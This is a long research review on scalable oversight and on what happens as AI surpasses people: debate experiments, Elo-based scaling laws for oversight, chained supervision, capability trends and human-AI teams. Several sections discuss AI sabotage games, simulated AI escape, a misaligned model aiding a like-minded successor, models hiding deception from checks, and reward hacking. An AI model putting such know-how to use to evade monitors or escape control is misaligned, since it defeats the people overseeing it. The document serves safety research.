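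In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 507 non-experts. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. By design, about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

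| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate, unlike consultancy, clearly improved people's judgements. But people were choosing between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time. The five human experiments averaged about 100 participants each, so a score of 57.6% isn't strong evidence that people did better than guessing. Debate mostly undid the harm of starting with a false belief, and good oversight would need to do far more.

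Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to other questions on the same topic, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support this claim.

The AI judges started with much higher scores, which makes improvement harder. Debate helped one of them and apparently hurt the other, and in most settings they gained far less from it than people did. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. When a panel of similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to change their answer if it was right than if it was wrong, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. These results are a problem for plans in which AI takes over the judging.

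*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the experiment with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant withheld relevant evidence, which an opposing debater can bring up.

In those experiments, debate's advantage often came from a text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. According to Carro and colleagues, debate doesn't consistently beat a judge who answers alone when the debaters and the judge have the same information, and one 2026 study found that it helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A superhuman AI would easily meet that condition. But its knowledge might be more like a grandmaster's intuition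 than a passage it could quote, and so might be impossible to convey in three turns of 100 words.

Researchers have begun to use debate for training as well as judging. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic argues about a proposed answer before a weaker judge decides whether to reward it. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which debate training led to less reward hacking, where models earn high scores without doing the task properly, than ordinary AI feedback did. In a third, training with a weaker judge made a model more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

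### How success falls as the gap widens

The weak-to-strong experiments show how the capability gap affects what a student learns. They don't show how it affects an overseer's chance of catching a system that is trying to get past it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this directly. They treat oversight as a contest and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating at a particular contest is O and the rating of the system trying to beat it is S, then the chance that oversight succeeds is:

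P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Evenly matched players each win half the time. An overseer wins 24% of the time when 200 points behind, 9% when 400 behind, and 1% when 800 behind.

These ratings measure skill at the contest. To connect them to general capability, Engels and colleagues use scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer. They assume that a model can't play at all below some level of general ability, and that above it, skill rises linearly with general ability until the model plays as well as anyone could. The slope can differ between overseeing and escaping oversight, so a more capable generation of models may favour one side.

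They had language models play four games and projected the chance of successful oversight when the target system is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find the sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
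| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. A judge who scores 51.7% in debate therefore does barely better than chance, although debate seems to do best by far of the four games and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites it as the most successful.

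The other figures may be too pessimistic. They are projections from straight lines fitted to the games, and in the games even the strongest models got only about half of their sabotaged programs past the weakest overseers. Cleverer models also weren't better at hiding sabotage, though they more often managed to write a program in which it worked. In the wargames, more capable models didn't escape more often, perhaps because they all used similar strategies. The models were also only playing a part the researchers had given them.

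In this model, the chance of success doesn't drop suddenly when the system becomes as capable as its overseer. It falls fastest when the two are evenly matched in the contest, by about 1.4 percentage points for every 10 points of rating. They may be evenly matched well before or well after they are equal in general ability, depending on which side the task favours.

The smooth curve is partly an assumption, since the Elo formula can't produce a jump. But the other experiments also had good results in some conditions and poor ones in others, with no sudden failure at the point where the student overtakes its supervisor. *The Oversight Game* (2025) says that a 2024 study of weak models judging strong ones showed oversight breaking down when the gap becomes too large. That would mean oversight fails some way past the point where the two models are equally capable.

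These experiments can't test what happens when there is no answer key. In the laboratory, researchers can see the oversight score fall, say from 60% to 40%, and know that they need a better method. If no person can tell which outputs are wrong, nobody can measure either score, and overseers may go on approving and rejecting work as confidently as before. A gradual decline in oversight can therefore become a different kind of problem when people can no longer notice it.

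### Supervising each generation with the one before

One commenter on Hubinger's essay argued that people will never have to supervise something vastly smarter than themselves. If the current generation of models is aligned, it can help people align the next, which will be only slightly more capable. The new model will be less capable than the old one for most of its training, so its developers can give it good values early and try to preserve them. The argument works like mathematical induction, and the commenter thought today's models had already established the first case.

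Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance of working. He worried that a misaligned model could help design a successor that shared its goals, and leave any attempt to seize power to that successor. He also expected each step to be bigger than the last because AI capability grows exponentially.

Another commenter asked in what units the growth is exponential. In computer chess, hardware became 100 to 1,000 times faster every decade from the 1960s to the 2020s, while the ratings of chess programs rose linearly, by about 400 points a decade. If the success of oversight depends on the gap in ratings, as Engels and colleagues assume, then exponential growth in computing power needn't make each step harder. Hubinger answered that the length of the tasks AI can do and the revenue it earns are both growing exponentially, though he accepted that both are hard to translate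 into the difficulty of oversight.

Burns and colleagues tried a version of the idea. On chess puzzles, they put two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest. Each intermediate model learned from the one below it and labelled data for the one above. The largest model did substantially better than when the smallest taught it directly. The improvement was small on the language benchmarks, and there was none on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Short steps help when one long step does much worse than several short ones, but in the preference task even the short steps worked badly.

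Engels and colleagues work out when a chain of overseers should succeed. Each one has to win its contest against the next, and a single defeat ruins the chain. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and skill at overseeing and at escaping oversight both rise point for point with general ability. Their equations then give:

| Number of steps | Neither side has an advantage at equal ability | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Overseer has an 800-point advantage |
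|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

In the first column, dividing the climb into shorter steps lowers its chance of success. Each contest becomes more even, but an overseer nearly as able as its opponent still loses more than half the time, and it has to win repeatedly. So besides small gaps in capability between generations, the chain needs contests in which the overseer usually beats an equal.

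Even then, success may not last. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life" as the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to 50%, if people must repeat the whole process at regular intervals. With the best figure in the table, 88%, that would take between five and six repetitions.

The calculation also treats each contest as independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than the work of different people, because models share weights, data and training methods. A model may share a blind spot with its successor and so approve the successor's mistakes.

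The commenter who proposed the induction supported it with an earlier experiment in "sandwiching", a method in which non-experts supervise a model with the help of AI and experts then check how well they did. He considered the result very encouraging. He later accepted that a proper test would probably have to wait for superhuman models, unless researchers used weak models in place of the people. He also listed things that would count against his view, such as the values of successive generations drifting further and further apart.

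### Whether checking is easier than producing

An overseer usually beats an equally capable system when checking work is easier than producing work that will pass the check. Christiano thinks this is the normal situation. In his 2022 list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, he considers the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. When a reader asked for five or ten examples, he said he thought this was true essentially all the time, though he had worked in only a few fields.

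The belief that solutions are generally easy to verify may explain much of the disagreement about AI risk. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives it as the best guess at what separates its author from Christiano. If the author assumed it were true, most of his other expectations would come to resemble Christiano's.

Critics give examples in which checking work looks harder than doing it. Suppose you pay a contractor to write part of an app. You get back a large amount of code and want to know whether it does what you asked and has no security holes. Software can prove such things in principle, but stating precisely what you want may take as much work as writing the code. Someone checking code also has to deal with whatever techniques its author chose, whereas the author can stick to ones they understand well.

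How hard it is to validate work probably depends on the field. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that a complex physical object such as an air conditioner is much harder to validate than a mathematical proof. Another participant thought the disagreement was very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because somebody would have to examine many different products in depth.

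Most examples from ordinary research also involve authors who want their work to be right. A reviewer who catches 90% of honest mistakes may catch a far smaller share of errors planted where reviewers don't look. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise.

If Christiano is right, oversight could still work after AI surpasses people at everything. The AI would by definition be better than people at checking too, but oversight depends on how human checking compares with the AI's ability to get bad work past it. Suppose people have a 200-point advantage when they and the AI are equally capable, and the AI then gains 100 points a year while they stay the same. People win 76% of the contests at first, 64% after one year, 50% after two, 24% after four and 9% after six. Their win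 rate falls gradually, with no sudden drop when the AI passes human level. The advantage delays the failure of oversight by two years, and a larger one would delay it for longer.

If people have the disadvantage instead, as with the contractor's code, they would start losing most contests before the AI became as capable as they are. Both cases could exist at once for different kinds of work.

### Checks that need no answer key

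Contradictory answers reveal an error even if nobody knows the right answer. A beginner can't judge whether a chess program is right to rate White as winning, but he can swap the colours, turn the board round and run the program again. Black now has the position White had, so if the program rates Black as losing, at least one of its evaluations is wrong.

Wen and colleagues describe a training method that uses such a check. The model receives two chatbot answers, A and B, and gives the probability that A is better. It then receives them in the opposite order and gives the probability that B is better. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If the model gives 90% for A and then 60% for B, the total is 150%, and its consistency score is only 0.5. A model could get a perfect consistency score by always giving 50%, so the method also rewards confidence. On the small models, the method recovered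 93% of the performance gap.

The check couldn't have done this alone, because a model that confidently prefers the worse answer in both orders also gets a perfect score. An earlier stage of the method looks for a pattern inside the strong model that separates better answers from worse ones, but this pattern doesn't show which side is better. The researchers' program chooses the side that agrees with the weak supervisor more often than not. So a supervisor who is right only slightly more than half the time can still provide the essential information about which side is better, as long as the strong model's own sense of what is better is the one people want.

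In a superhuman system, the strongest internal pattern might separate what people would approve of from what they wouldn't, and human supervisors would agree with that pattern even more often than with the truth. If the system was lying, it could also keep its answers consistent better than people could. Consistency checks are good at catching carelessness, which should become rarer as systems improve, but they are much less useful for detecting deliberate deception.

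Hubinger places more hope in looking inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. He expects judging models by their behaviour to become steadily harder, but sees no similar reason why their thinking must become harder to inspect. A more capable model can pretend more convincingly during a test, but it isn't clearly better at not thinking about the pretence. He added in the comments that this may not be enough, because people might reliably detect misalignment without having a good way to fix it. A model trained to remove the warning signs might learn only to hide them.

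## How capability measures behaved as machines passed people

Programs for chess, Go and image recognition surpassed the best people years ago. Their performance over time is the most direct evidence on whether measures of capability jump, change slope or stall when a machine passes human level.

### Chess

The first program able to play a complete game of chess, in 1957, was already about as good as a human beginner, with an Elo rating of around 800. The best program overtook the best person in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. These dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

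Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while passing through the human range and about 47 a year afterwards. A gain of 47 points means each year's best program would score about 57% against the previous year's.

The rating for 1957 comes from a book that gives no source. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a more reliable series, which the Swedish Chess Computer Association compiles by playing programs against one another. It begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631. Ratings then rose by about 58 points a year through 2006. On those figures, progress slowed a little after programs passed people.

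AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump in the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018, equal to about four years of ordinary progress. It happened in 2008, two years after machines passed people. The association had moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared, and the new hardware seems to account for about 120 points of the jump.

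It is uncertain when chess programs passed people. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, *A closer look at chess scalings* says programs had passed human level by 2005, and AI Impacts' comparison of ratings gives 2006. Someone who saw only the programs' ratings over time, without a human rating for comparison, couldn't have identified any of these dates.

### Go and image recognition

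Go programs also took more than thirty years to get from beginner to champion, but their progress was less even. Katja Grace of AI Impacts dates beginner level to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes the end of that period as a leap, in which programs went within six months from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to defeating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one.

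In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated the size of the leap. He put the earlier pace of progress at about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best system ended up about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put the system about 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano lowered this figure because DeepMind used more hardware during games and because self-play exaggerates ratings at the top. His best guess was about ten years, roughly twice his first estimate.

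Yudkowsky thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap, and suspected someone had chosen the measure in hindsight to make it look ordinary. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Go programs' ratings began rising steeply before they reached the level of human champions and kept rising steeply after they passed it. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May, a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. Someone looking at a graph of these ratings might well guess to within a year or two when the programs passed the champions.

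Christiano attributes the jump to a rich laboratory entering a neglected field, so they would really have found the date it entered. The timing may not be pure chance, since a famous champion makes a good target once programs are a few years short of beating him. That gives a reason to expect jumps near human level in games with famous champions, but it hardly applies to the last item on a list of everything people can do.

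Image classifiers crossed the human range much faster. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. The best entry misidentified 28.2% of the pictures in 2010 and 15.3% in 2012, and the best program in 2015 misidentified 4.5%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) compares these figures with error rates of 19% for an untrained person and 5.1% for a trained one, so programs took three years to cross the range.

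The human scores are rough estimates. The untrained score is the median of five people, all AI Impacts researchers or their friends. The trained score comes from the better of two annotators. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how well a champion would score.

Progress since 2015 has been slower, according to AI Impacts, but the slowdown partly depends on the scale used. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) first described progress in image recognition as slowing down and then withdrew the remark, because a program that is right 95% of the time can gain only five more percentage points. On a logarithmic scale of errors, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line with one jump, in 2012, when programs in the contest began using deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). The 2012 winner was also the first program to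 beat an untrained person, but the jump came from the new method rather than from passing the human score.

| Skill | Time from beginner to best human | Pace before | Pace during | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49 years | None, as the first full program played like a beginner | 43 Elo points a year | 47 Elo points a year |
| Go | Over 30 years | Unknown | About 200 Elo points a year, then a jump | About 360 Elo points in five months |
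| ImageNet | 3 years | Errors fell by 26% a year | Errors fell by 34% a year | Slower |

Progress in other games was slow, more like chess than ImageNet. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for draughts and about 20 for the computer game StarCraft, though the StarCraft figure only runs up to high professional play. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, an interview with Filan, Grace said people still claim that narrow AI tends to reach mediocre human level and then shoot past everyone. As far as she could tell, getting from one to the other often takes decades, though she hadn't checked every skill systematically.

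### Whether general AI would cross as slowly

Chess may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will cross the range of human general intelligence, because people differ so much in how long they have practised. A commenter on *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015) compared a chess beginner and a grandmaster to the same language model before and after extra training on British history. The gap reflects training much more than general intelligence. On this view, the range of human general intelligence could be narrow enough for AI to cross quickly, even though the range of human chess skill is wide.

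Grace herself pointed out that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time computing power doubles. By a very rough calculation, doubling brain size would add about 300 points to a person's rating. At that rate, going from 800 to 2900 Elo would take seven doublings instead of 35 to 70. If general AI used hardware as well as brains do, it could pass through the human range several times faster than chess programs did. The 300-point figure depends on a weak correlation between brain size and intelligence and on an unexplained estimate for chess, so it shows only that a fast crossing is possible.

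Both arguments are about how long machines take to cross the range of human ability. Neither implies that the pace changes at the top of that range, and a fast crossing would look as smooth as a slow one on a graph with a finer time scale.

### Where jumps in technology have come from

AI Impacts also looked for jumps outside AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measured how many years early an advance arrived. If a record stands at 600 units and normally rises by two a year, but reaches 800 in five years, then a hundred years of progress have arrived in five, which counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

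AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, but the researchers had picked trends they expected to jump, so the true rate is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* puts the rate at about 4 in 50 technologies and warns that even this may be too high. Two of AI Impacts' trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. AI Impacts did not include Go, which would just about qualify as a ten-year jump by Christiano's estimate.

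One of the largest jumps described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) was in the strength of explosives. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Building them took newly discovered physics, a huge budget and a reaction that needs a minimum amount of material to work at all.

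The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, so years of improvement showed up in the record all at once.

This is the closest historical parallel to the idea of a jump when AI masters the last human skill. Even when every part improves smoothly, the whole can jump once the last missing part is in place. In the ten-skill example, the joint result began rising faster in year 20 but didn't jump, because a person had been doing the negotiating until then, whereas nothing could make up for an aeroplane's lack of range. So a jump at full superiority is most likely in work where people can't easily fill in for the machine, for example because it runs too fast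 for them to take part.

Such a jump doesn't have to be a surprise. Grace thinks anyone who had tracked rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957.

### General measures since 2023

Chess ratings cover one skill, but the research organisation Epoch AI publishes a measure of AI capability overall, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a combination of nearly 40 tests. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 in September.

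Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by others put the recent doubling time at about four months.

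Neither measure shows where human level is. Epoch AI's tables list only models. METR uses human working time as its unit, but a twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model is as good as a person working for twelve hours, since the model still fails half of the tasks that take a person that long. Judging whether the speed-up coincided with AI passing people therefore requires looking at what models could do at the time.

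In 2024, the leading AI models probably still failed at least half of the tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled person an hour. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes about half the time. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. AI had surpassed people at some things long before 2024 and would surpass them at others later, but it did not come close to surpassing them in general that year.

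A change in training explains the acceleration better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and developers reward success. Since September 2024 the best models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for those without reasoning.

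The dates fit less well, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the bend in the index. Epoch AI places the bend in METR's measure in October, but *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places it in February or March and finds that several non-reasoning models fit the faster trend. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, because Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* looks for a single breakpoint and says that real accelerations may be more gradual.

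The bend itself may not be real. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no scale of general capability has natural units, so a step from 150 to 165 needn't be the same improvement as one from 120 to 135. People also write new tests in response to what current models can do, so a shared fault might make both measures bend, and their agreement wouldn't show that the bend is real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures, but this supports a real bend only if the measures have different faults.

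The choice of scale can make progress look like a straight line as well as a bend. The same recent progress looks linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential when measured in METR's hours. The index's steady rise since late 2024 is therefore only modest evidence that nothing special happened as models overtook people at one kind of work after another.

### Tests with a human score

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In ARC-AGI-2, which it released in March 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people in a test panel, and the average participant got about 60%. The leading models at the time scored in the low single digits. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%, which is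 well above the average participant's score but well below the 100% that the panel's members achieved between them.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and its later result pages, the best AI score was 0.5% at release, 30% in July and 62.7% on 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

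That is one of the fastest rises on record, and nothing comparable happened to the index, which went from about 158.6 in March to 167 in September. This is only slightly faster than its usual pace. The two results fit together because a single test is sensitive over only a narrow range of ability. As a made-up example, suppose that a model with ability A takes a test of difficulty D and that its score is:

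Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − D)/2))

A model 10 points below a test's difficulty scores 0.7%, one that matches it scores 50%, and one 10 points above it scores 99.3%. Models improving by 14 points a year would take 17 months to go from 0.7% to 99.3%, with most of the rise in the middle few months. People tend to notice a test when its score is rising quickly, so steady progress can feel like a series of sudden breakthroughs.

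The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra on the same day with different software, which managed the model's context using OpenAI's own method. The model scored 99.9%. Whether AI had reached human level on this test in September 2026 therefore depends on which software counts as part of the AI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models.

### What people still do better

An average over 40 tests gives little information about the lowest score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. The first results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience in this way, whereas people do so whenever they take up a game or start a job. Models that could already do advanced mathematics had this weakness, though it may have shrunk since, because the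 results came out before GPT-6 Astra.

Systems can also be uneven within a single skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human champion. They trained a second program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of its games. It won by using a trap rather than by playing Go well. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late to save it.

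People could copy the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that had not been exposed to it.

A human champion would see the threat to the ring of stones and save it. So six years after AlphaGo beat the best player in the world, people still understood some positions better than the machines did. This weakness didn't show up in any rating list, because an Elo rating predicts results against ordinary opponents, and they hadn't tried the attack.

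Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences, including repeated training against attackers, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

So Go programs may not be better than humans in every way, even at Go. For most purposes the blind spot hardly matters, because a program that beats every champion is still extremely useful. But such a blind spot matters a great deal when someone is looking for it, as a person attacking an AI guard would be, or an AI trying to get past its overseers.

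### When the tests run out

Capability curves in chess and Go could continue past human level because the rules determine the winner. Most tests of general AI depend on people to write the questions and mark the answers, and these tests have begun to fail.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by specialists. The best score on its top tier was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, Epoch AI had to publish a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

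SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had a similar fault. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 tasks are 16% of the whole set, so a flawless programmer could have scored only 84%. A model could do better if it had seen the expected answers in training, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems, so a higher score near the top of the scale might reflect memorization rather than better programming.

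METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are hard to add because someone has to measure how long they take a person. A task that takes a skilled programmer a year takes a year to time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that time.

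Researchers can still measure a system when nobody can write or mark the test, as long as something other than human judgement supplies the answer. They can let systems compete, as in chess, and convert the results into ratings. They can also express one program's lead in computing power, by giving the weaker program more time until the two play equally well. Using an experiment of this general kind, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the recent progress in computer chess to computing power and the rest to better software. But competition measures only how systems compare with one another, and the attack on KataGo shows that such comparisons can miss weaknesses.

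Some problems are hard to solve and easy to check. Nobody needs to know the prime factors of a huge number in advance, because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. A small program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however strange the ideas in it. (It can't tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means.)

Researchers can also test systems on forecasts, which doesn't require anyone to know the answers in advance. Suppose two systems forecast whether a new drug will pass its trial, and the penalty is the square of the error. If the drug passes, a forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 60% gets 0.16. Over hundreds of questions, the better forecaster gets the lower total penalty. However, researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and longer plans take longer to test.

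Examiners can also start from a known answer, by hiding a fault in a large program and checking whether the system finds it. Hubinger used the same idea in building deliberately misaligned models. But examiners can plant only the faults they can think of, so a system with a perfect score might still miss others.

All these methods work best for tasks with a definite result. People's opinions have usually been the only way to score work such as a draft treaty or a plan to reorganise a hospital. Once models are better than the experts, rising scores may only mean that the models are getting better at pleasing the people who give them.

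## What people still contribute once machines are better

Even those who think nothing special happens when AI surpasses people at everything still expect it to become harder and harder for people to do anything useful. Chess is a good test of this, because people kept trying to help chess programs for years after the programs had beaten them.

### Teams of people and chess programs

In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the programs cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

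Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 online tournament that anyone could enter with any mixture of people and programs. Teams that combined the two did better than even the strongest programs playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament, and Kasparov credited their skill at getting the programs to analyze the right positions deeply.

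Programs did not pass the best human until 2006, according to AI Impacts' comparison of ratings, so the 2005 result shows that people could help a program roughly as strong as themselves. The evidence for later years is weaker. Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016) reports that in a 2014 tournament teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42, but these totals mean little unless we know how many games each side played and how fast their computers were. Human help therefore remained useful for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and perhaps for 17 or more.

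Nobody can say exactly when human help stopped improving a chess program's play, because tournaments that allowed such teams became rare. The closest remaining test is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any program. Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws, so people seldom find anything that an opponent's program can't handle. The reason may lie as much in chess as in people. If programs already play almost perfectly, no helper can add much, whereas AI research is nowhere near such a limit.

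A person can help a better machine only by knowing when to overrule it. Suppose a program picks the right move in 90 of 100 positions, and a human partner corrects four of its ten mistakes. If the partner also replaces two good moves with bad ones, the team gets 92 right, but if the partner replaces six, it gets 88, fewer than the program alone.

The partner's task becomes harder as the program improves, even if he gets no worse at spotting mistakes. If he always catches 40% of them and the program is right 90% of the time, he improves on the program only if he spoils less than about 4% of its good moves. That limit falls to 0.4% when the program is right 99% of the time, and to 0.04% at 99.9%. By 2020 the best program was about 700 rating points above Kasparov's peak. A player that far behind would be expected to score less than 2% against it, and would need extraordinary judgement about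 when to interfere.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for the same pattern outside chess. They pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

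The average combines two opposite results. In tasks where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. In tasks where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. People using AI still did considerably better than people without it.

This is the clearest evidence for Yampolskiy's prediction that the human contribution will vanish and then turn negative. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most involved choosing between fixed options, such as deciding whether a review was fake. Only about a tenth of the effects came from tasks where people and AI created something, and the combinations seemed to do better there. A person working on a whole essay or program can improve one part and leave the rest alone.

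Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a safety reviewer. A reviewer might check 1,000 of an AI's decisions, wrongly block 20 good ones, causing 1 unit of harm each time, and stop one disaster that would have caused 500. He would have made 19 more wrong decisions than the AI alone, but prevented 480 more units of harm than he caused. Researchers who counted only correct decisions would conclude that he should be removed.

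People can also learn from a machine that is better than they are. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for chess concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the game. They kept the concepts that didn't appear in human games and that another neural network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers to similar puzzles, and tried some new ones. All four did better on the new puzzles.

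Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the experiment had only four players and no comparison group. The grandmasters also remained far weaker than AlphaZero. Still, the experiment suggests that people can get better at judging a superior system's work as the system improves. How much this helps depends on whether the system's ideas can be taught, and the researchers deliberately picked ones that could.

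### Producing research

A chess player's only job is to find good moves. In most other work, people also check the results, choose the goals and have authority over what happens. AI research involves all of these, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI now does.

Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one step below full autonomy and means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous on any of it.

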